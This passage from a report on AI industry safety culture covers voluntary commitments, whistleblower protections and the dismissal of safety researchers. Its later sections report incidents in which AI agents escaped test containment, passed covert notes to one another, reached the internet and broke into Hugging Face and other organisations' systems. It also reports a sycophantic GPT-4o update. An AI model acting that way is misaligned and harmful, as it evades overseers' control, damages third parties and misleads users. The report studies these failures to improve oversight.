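The contrast supports this view but can't establish it, because the two industries differed in too many ways. INPO had fewer members. Most were electricity companies, and state regulators set their prices and gave each its own territory. A company could therefore close a reactor for repairs without losing its customers to a rival. The members also knew that a meltdown at any plant could lead the public to demand that every plant close. Nobody can tell from two cases whether the penalties, the lack of competition or the shared fear made the difference.

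Researchers also measured different outcomes for the two programs. The case against Responsible Care mostly concerns pollution, while the case for INPO concerns accidents, and Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution. Every American nuclear company joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which may explain some of the improvement that Rees saw.

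Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more optimistic about industry-led safety work in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They draw lessons from nuclear power and aviation for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up in 2023. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and any one of them could ruin the reputation of the rest. But AI companies compete as hard as any in the chemical industry, and the United States has no regulator comparable to the NRC that can shut down a training run.

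### Scoring the promises of AI companies

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Suleyman's Inflection, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. A year later, nine more companies had joined. The commitments included having models tested before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score all 16 companies that made the commitments, based on what they had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

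The companies probably say little about their security, partly to avoid helping thieves. They are unlikely to have neglected this promise more than the others, since it is the one they have most reason to keep for their own sake. A score of zero could mean that a company has no protection or that it has excellent but undisclosed protection. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

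Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments had changed what a company does. King and Lenox had emissions data from before Responsible Care began and from companies that never joined. The AI scores have neither a baseline nor a comparison group, so a company could score well for things it was already doing in 2022. There is also no AI equivalent of the Toxic Release Inventory that would require every developer, whether or not it had signed the commitments, to report the same facts each year.

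Companies made a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, and later twenty, agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a document. Twelve companies, 60% of the signatories, had published one by late 2025, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Some were late; xAI, for example, had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. Stelling and colleagues gave the documents low scores, which suggests that their contents were also thin.

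It is harder to check whether companies keep to the contents of their commitments, partly because the wording is open to interpretation. In March 2025 Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public, but it published a safety report only some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had labelled the first version "experimental" and maintained that it was keeping its promises. Nobody had the authority to rule on the dispute, so it went unresolved.

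Courts might one day enforce voluntary AI standards. Kierans and colleagues argue that these standards already have some legal force in the United States, because judges decide whether a company was negligent by asking what reasonable practice would have been. They cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owners were held liable for having no working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. On this argument, a company that ignored a well-known safety standard could lose in court even if its competitors ignored it too. But King and Lenox expected chemical companies to use a shared standard as a defence, and AI companies could do the same. Lawyers worried about liability may also advise a company to promise less.

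### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. This was close to the advance decisions that Kroll and colleagues recommend. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published frameworks of their own, and Anthropic takes some credit for that.

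Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's safety goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

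Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. It said the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also said that the science of testing models had turned out less clear-cut than it had hoped, that governments had become less interested in regulation, and that no company could meet the old policy's strictest safeguards on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping wouldn't help anyone while competitors were racing ahead.

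Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, thought publishing more about risks was sensible but worried about losing a fixed threshold. Without one, he told Time, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Another obvious objection is that Anthropic already knew about competition in 2023. A pledge to pause is easy to keep while a company's models are weak, and it is only useful if it still holds when the models are dangerous and rivals are close behind.

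Anthropic's argument has some merit. If three companies are level and the most careful one pauses, the other two will probably carry on, and the careful company would lose a great deal for little benefit. But each of the three can reason in the same way, just as Suleyman's competitors could all have used his argument from incentives. If all of them adopted Anthropic's new condition, at most one could be bound by it at any time, and in a close race, when production pressure is strongest, none would be. OpenAI had moved in this direction in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

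By the test Barkett and colleagues proposed, this looks more like drift than learning. Anthropic mentioned what it had learned about testing models, but it dropped the pledge to pause mainly because of competition. However, normalisation of deviance usually happens without anyone deciding on it, whereas Anthropic announced and explained its decision. It also avoided decoupling, at least on this point. Keeping the pledge on its website with no intention of honouring it would have looked better but been less honest.

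This is one case, and no developer is publicly known to have faced the choice the old pledge described, between acting on a finished test result and keeping up with a rival's launch. Still, the case suggests that a company's promise to make a large sacrifice alone won't last long in a close race, even if the company meant it. A promise to stop if the others stop too would be easier to keep, because it wouldn't mean losing the market to a rival, but each company would need a way to check that the others had stopped.

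The law only partly holds AI companies to their published commitments. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

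## What makes people report mistakes, and what silences them?

California can fine an AI company for breaking its own safety framework only if the state finds out, and the people most likely to know work for the company. Experience in aviation and medicine suggests that people report mistakes when they don't expect punishment and think someone will act on the report. AI companies promise their staff some protection from punishment and some follow-up on reports, and a few laws back these promises, but almost none of this covers what an employee tells an outside safety researcher. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers after a leak investigation that looked into staff contact with outside safety researchers.

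### How aviation collects its mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

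The FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA knew a lot about aviation and had no power to punish anyone. It has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with FAA funding.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and dispatchers can file a report with NASA. They describe what happened and why, and put their name and telephone number on a separate strip. At least two analysts read each report, looking first for hazards that need immediate action, and they may phone the reporter for details. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy. It deletes the names of people and companies from the report, and removes or makes less specific the dates, times and anything else that could identify the reporter.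 NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

The returned strip also protects the pilot. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, such as from radar records, the pilot can use the strip to prove they reported it. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot filed within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently, and has had no violation in the previous five years. FAA rules also forbid the agency from using the report itself against the pilot. This protection excludes accidents, crimes, and conduct that shows a pilot to be unqualified or incompetent. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached.

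Suppose a pilot reports that he nearly flew to the wrong navigation point because two points near the same airport have names that sound alike over the radio. NASA can alert the FAA office responsible for the names. It can't make the FAA change them, but it can warn other pilots through its monthly newsletter, *Callback*. It also puts a fraction of the reports into a searchable public database.

NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, and in recent years about 100,000 a year. Nobody can calculate accident rates from them, because people choose whether to report and NASA does not verify most of what they write. NASA warns users of the database that the number of reports about a problem is only a minimum for how often it occurred. The FAA's waiver also skews the reports, because a pilot who knows a controller saw him stray from his altitude has more reason to file than one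 whose mistake nobody saw. The reports can still be used to identify hazards without a rate, since one believable report about two confusing names is reason enough to change one of them.

It is harder to show that the system has prevented crashes. Flying in the United States has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, and after the TWA crash the FAA made airlines install an instrument that warns crews when they are about to fly into the ground. There was no comparison group of airlines without a reporting system. The evidence is mainly particular hazards that somebody fixed after an alert, so the system very likely helped, but we don't know how much.

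An AI version of the aviation reporting system could copy its independent receiver and reporting deadline, but removing names would protect reporters less. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models and perhaps six people work on a given monitor, so a description of the fault might identify them. It might also reveal how the company builds its models, a risk airline pilots rarely face when they report.

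### How to decide who is to blame

The FAA's waiver applies only to inadvertent violations, so somebody has to decide what counts as inadvertent. A just culture needs the same decision for every serious mistake. Reason proposed making it with a fixed series of questions, roughly as follows:

1. Did the person intend both the action and the harm? If so, it was sabotage.
2. Was the person drunk, drugged or ill at the time?
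3. Did the person knowingly break a safety rule? If so, was the rule available, understandable and workable?
4. Would a colleague with the same training have done the same in the same situation? (Reason called this the substitution test.)
5. Has the person done this kind of thing before?

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab is trying to rescue a training run at two in the morning. One program is flooding the logs with repeated messages, so she switches off its logging. She doesn't know that a safety monitor uses the same log to detect whether AI agents in the run are trying to reach the internet. For nine hours, the monitor has no data to check. She finds out the next day and reports her mistake.

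She was sober, and she switched off the setting to quiet a noisy program, without meaning to cut off the monitor's data. She knowingly broke a rule that a second engineer must approve any change to a live run. But the rule wasn't workable, because the lab had nobody on duty at night to approve changes, and her managers had known for months that people skipped this step. Her manager showed the setting to four colleagues without telling them what had happened, and three would have switched it off too. She has never done anything similar. The lab should therefore not punish her. It should separate the setting's two functions, add an alarm that sounds when the monitor stops receiving data, and put an approver on the night shift.

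The result changes if she knew what the setting did and used it because the monitor was slowing a run that was due on Friday. In that case, David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought just culture into American hospitals, would coach her if she had gradually come to think the risk was trivial, as people around her had. He would discipline her if she knew the risk was serious and took it anyway.

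None of the five questions is about how much harm resulted. If the agents had used those nine hours to break into another company, the engineer's answers would be the same, and her treatment should be too. A lab would find this very difficult to stick to while journalists were asking about the incident, and its staff would learn more from what it did then than from its written policy.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that the line between an honest mistake and recklessness doesn't exist until somebody draws it, so who draws it matters most. In the engineer's case, the managers who let the approval rule lapse would also judge whether the rule was workable. A panel that includes engineers from other teams would be more credible. There is also little evidence that the procedure increases reporting. In a study published in 2018, Marc Edwards surveyed American hospitals and found that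 most had adopted just culture, but he concluded that it had not made staff more willing to report.

### Speaking up in front of colleagues

People usually mention mistakes in conversation before anyone fills in a form, if they mention them at all. The main concept in the study of such conversations is psychological safety, which Edmondson defined in 1999 as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning the boss. Her earlier hospital study had found more recorded errors in the better teams.

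She tested the idea on 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer. Members rated statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." Teams that felt safer did more of what she called learning behaviour, including asking for feedback and discussing errors, and teams that did more of it also performed better. A team's confidence in its own ability did not predict learning once she controlled for psychological safety. The study covered only one company, and its statistics can't rule out that success makes a team feel safe.

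Later reviews support the basic link. Frazier and colleagues (2017) pooled 136 samples with more than 22,000 people and found that psychological safety goes together with learning, performance and information sharing. Sanner and Bunderson (2015) found that the link with learning and performance is stronger in work that demands a lot of knowledge and creativity, which describes AI research fairly well. There is less evidence that managers can create psychological safety. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) reviewed attempts to do so in healthcare and found mixed results.

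Fear is only one reason for keeping quiet. In a study published in 2003, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in various industries, and 85% remembered at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many worried about being seen as a troublemaker or damaging a relationship, but others thought that speaking up would make no difference. A promise not to punish anyone does nothing for the second group, who need to see that somebody acted on the last report.

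Psychological safety also describes a team rather than a whole company. A researcher may argue comfortably with her manager every day and still be afraid of the security department or the lawyers who wrote her contract.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the amount he risked at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

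In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, support open criticism, and set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal activity, but the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal.

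The last request was the hardest for a company to accept, since it would let employees decide when a secret had become a matter of public safety. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, that April over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

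OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that no other company in its AI Safety Index had published its full whistleblowing policy. Employees can show a published policy to a lawyer before using it, and outsiders can compare it with what the company does. But they can't use it to establish why a particular person was fired. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Few people in her position could prove that they were fired in retaliation.

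### What the law protects

California's law on safety frameworks, SB 53, also protects employees of large developers whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law sets a high bar for "catastrophic", which broadly means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

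Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and inform their directors at least every quarter. In court, an employee has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway. This burden of proof would help the employee in cases like the January dismissal.

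California's AI law has two important gaps in its whistleblower protections. The first is in who qualifies. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who works on advertising and happens to see an alarming test result may have no protection. The second gap is in who may receive the report. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the matter, but not to a journalist or a non-profit evaluator such as METR.

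In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office opened its own channel for people who work with AI providers to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. They can report anonymously in any EU language and exchange encrypted messages with officials afterwards. The AI Act also extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to such reports from August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco could probably use the channel, but if she were fired for reporting, she would have trouble relying on European employment law to get her job back.

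The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and tried in late September 2026 to pass it quickly by unanimous consent. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect contractors and current and former employees who report security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even when the danger breaks no existing law.

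A broader draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would combine whistleblower protections with independent audits and incident reporting. But Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that it would also override, for three years, state laws on model development. Whether employees would be better off depends on what would happen to SB 53's protections.

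### The dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Before joining, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, which Wang co-authored, on the chain of thought. This is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. Researchers can read it to see whether the model is planning something it shouldn't, and the paper urged companies to preserve that ability.

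*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the most detailed account of the dismissals. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI, then wrote a similar proposal with colleagues and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he removed company secrets before sending his version to Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

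In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. OpenAI made Korbak the main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little.

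On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source, and that month its security team asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear. About a week later, on 1 October according to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI called the three into separate, simultaneous meetings and fired them.

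The three say that OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them and put nothing in writing. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a reprinted NPR report, quotes their public posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that he had supposedly talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked secrets. Wang wrote that she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for her work and had asked OpenAI to remove it almost a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

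All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. They believe OpenAI used the investigation as a pretext to get rid of outspoken critics.

OpenAI denies this. In a statement on 9 October (The Indian Express, 2026), it said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. It also said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It told NPR that each of them had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Wall Street Journal that Signal wasn't an approved channel, though this was not the only reason, and that it did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself.

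In these statements OpenAI did not identify the information, explain what each person had done with it, or say whether it had found the source of the leak. It said it generally keeps employment matters private. thezvi, a newsletter that mostly sympathises with the researchers, grants that there can be good legal and ethical reasons for this. It also notes that Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and happy to be allowed to say so. That is some evidence that the company tolerated criticism, though the dismissal of three prominent critics on one day is some evidence that it had stopped doing so. Balesni was not certain of the motive. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes his hope that it was only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

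On 29 October, 20 House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They also asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to answer by 13 November.

The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the two employees did speak up, but the executives set their warning aside because of production pressure.

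### Guarding secrets and talking to evaluators

OpenAI has real reasons to worry about its secrets. In October police arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. Employees had warned for years that too many people could read internal technical documents, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). A company in this position will want a record of what its staff tell outsiders. Disappearing messages remove that record, including any part that could clear the sender.

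Evaluators need to hear things that staff won't say with their employer listening. Aviation solves this by sending reports to a body that the airlines don't control, which then destroys the names. An AI company that did the same would lose its best way to trace a leak. Korbak faced this conflict as METR's contact, because doing that job well made him look more like a leaker.

Reason's questions would help to judge the case if the facts were public. Did OpenAI have a rule on how to talk to METR, and could people follow it? Would other researchers have done the same (the substitution test)? Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If half of his colleagues used them too, he would pass the substitution test on that point. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI knows of something much worse.

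The people who still work there can't either, and this can silence them even if OpenAI was right. If they don't know exactly what a colleague did wrong, their safest course is to avoid everything he did, including speaking to evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. No published survey shows how many feel this way, and people who contact a dismissed colleague are probably more worried than most.

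In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could do this with little effort and without discussing the dismissals. Anthropic has partly done it. When it agreed in October to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, it said that its employees should share information with them, except in certain categories, such as model architectures. An Anthropic engineer can therefore know before a conversation what she has to leave out.

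The exception is a problem, though, because the designs that worried Balesni and Korbak were model architectures. A rule like Anthropic's would have protected most of what they might have told an evaluator, but not a warning about the danger they thought most important. A company could let a few named evaluators hear about architectures under strict confidentiality, and have a third party keep sealed records of the conversations, opened only on specific evidence of a leak. This would still require some trust on both sides, but less than either side needed in September.

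Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the firings expose the risks of letting the industry supervise itself. His view is unsurprising, since he helps AI whistleblowers for a living, but outside assessors do depend on what staff will tell them. In November, OpenAI brought in assessors from four organisations, including Apollo Research. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the company has to be involved before any substantive conversation. If an engineer without that approval wanted to report that her manager had ignored a failed test, the company would have to know that she was talking to the assessors.

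## What have AI companies learned from their own failures?

A company that hears about a mistake still has to find out why it happened, change something, and let outsiders check whether the change worked. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of their own failures and stopped valuable work to deal with them. But they have mostly investigated themselves, and have changed their technical safeguards more than the assumptions behind the failures.

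The table compares three cases, based mainly on what the companies have published. CrowdStrike is a security company that OpenAI hired.

| | OpenAI's GPT-4o update (April 2025) | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face (July 2026) | Anthropic's models and three organisations (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the fault came to light | Use of the model after launch | An internal alert, then evidence from Hugging Face | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
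| Time to disclosure | Days for a short account, eight days for a full one | Eight days after the attack ended, one day after OpenAI connected it to its agents | Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, but months after the earliest tests involved |
| Who investigated | OpenAI | OpenAI with CrowdStrike; METR and Redwood Research studied the agents | Anthropic, with a METR review planned |
| What changed | Bad behaviour can block a launch | More layers of containment, wider monitoring, a rule on when to pause | More layers of containment, live monitoring, rules for outside testers |
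| Outside check of the change | None announced | CrowdStrike advised on changes; no published check | None announced by the end of August |

### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see a problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

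OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short, and Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which reminded him of a good review after a service outage.

According to this second account, OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

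The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, and its published rules for the model discouraged flattery, but no test before launch measured sycophancy. The company decided to launch the update rather than hold it back because of a few people's impressions.

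Like Thiokol's engineers, the testers had a worry they couldn't prove. The numbers that seemed to contradict them were also misleading. Many people enjoy flattery, so a trial that asks users which model they prefer may favour the more flattering one.

OpenAI promised to add a test for sycophancy and to announce even small updates. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measure or testers' impressions. This last promise is the most valuable because it changes the grounds for stopping a launch.

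This promise is also the hardest to check from outside. An auditor would need a record of every update since OpenAI made it, including which ones made testers uneasy and what happened next. If testers had doubts about 12 updates and OpenAI launched all 12 on schedule, the promise probably made little difference.

At least eight US states have since sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Among other things, they allege that the chatbot preys on vulnerable people by pretending to be agreeable and compassionate. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model. The problem of an overly agreeable chatbot is still in dispute, but the suits don't establish that the 2025 changes failed.

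### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. AI agents running on the models escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

Staff had seen signs of trouble well before this. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the following sequence:

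- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found agents using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed a shared server, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI shut the server down, blocked the routes it knew about and reported the software flaw to the manufacturer.
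- On 7 July, the tests resumed. By the next day, agents were on the internet again and had built a new message board.

People and tools detected the fault, and responders received reports, but nobody with enough authority treated it as a reason to stop. OpenAI explains that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, which is an example of the structural secrecy also found at NASA.

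It doesn't explain the advice of 27 June, because the responders who looked into that alert did know about the message board. They may have thought strange behaviour was normal in a test of hacking ability. Agents had been leaving one another notes for more than six weeks without obvious harm, which is how normalisation of deviance begins. OpenAI's account of that day gives no reason for the advice, so the staff may simply have judged the evidence too weak.

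Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents inside its own network. Responders investigating the alert found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that they matched the ones its attacker had taken. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the following day.

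OpenAI can fairly claim to have disclosed the attack quickly once it understood what had happened. Its monitoring was less impressive, because the alert that started the investigation was about later activity on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect its agents to the attack if Hugging Face had not investigated and published first.

The first attempt to shut the models down was also incomplete. Staff had reported by 23 July that all work with this family of research models had stopped, but six days later they found and shut down another version.

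OpenAI then added more containment layers and extended its monitoring of what models write while they reason. It says this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but an alert had reached responders on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and the test continued.

A new rule addresses this weakness more directly by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue an activity after an alert. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software to stop a test automatically when nobody answers an alert, and on clearer rules about who may order a pause.

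An outside auditor could check the 30-minute rule from a log of alerts. If responders received 200 alerts in six months, took over half an hour to settle 40 of them and paused nothing, they would not be following the rule. If they paused 40 times and managers then pressed them to dismiss alerts as false more quickly, the log would look better even though the rule had become weaker. The auditor would therefore have to reopen some of the dismissed alerts.

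### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's account, reposted by beSpacific as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed no further information important to their conclusions.

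The investigators' report ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They could learn a lot about the agents from that week, but the most revealing human decisions came earlier, when an internal team saw the message board in May, on-call staff let a test continue in June, and responders closed the known routes on 5 and 6 July. An investigation of OpenAI's safety culture would have started with those decisions.

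OpenAI's own report also focuses on technical lessons. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and says it is reviewing its procedures separately. Security specialists quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) thought the report left open what standards and governance structures the industry should adopt.

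A LessWrong reader of METR and Redwood's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. This is a little harsh, since few companies let critics read their records within weeks of an accident. But the reader was right that a company shouldn't choose which week of its accident the investigators examine.

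### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The tests had taken place in an outside company's environment that was connected to the internet by mistake. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the faulty tests went back to April.

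This is probably the best example so far of the benefit Suleyman hoped for if companies shared their failures promptly. Nine days after one company admitted a failure, another had found and announced its own. But Anthropic had missed the breaches until a competitor's accident prompted it to look. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it had only run automated reviews of a sample of the records afterwards.

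Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the correct configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own tests. It then built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation and confirm that the task is possible, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.

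They also have to tell the model what it must not do. In the faulty tests, Claude had been falsely told that it had no internet access. Anthropic thinks this may have made the model doubt that the systems it reached were real.

Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the July incidents, because they happened in another company's environment. This is accurate but rather narrow, because Anthropic had supplied the models with reduced safeguards and introduced these rules for outside testers only after the breaches.

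From April, Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Few companies give up that much product work for safety unless a public accident forces them to. The staff worked hard on the dangers they expected, but the models were getting out during evaluations. Anthropic acknowledges that its effort missed these, especially those run by outsiders.

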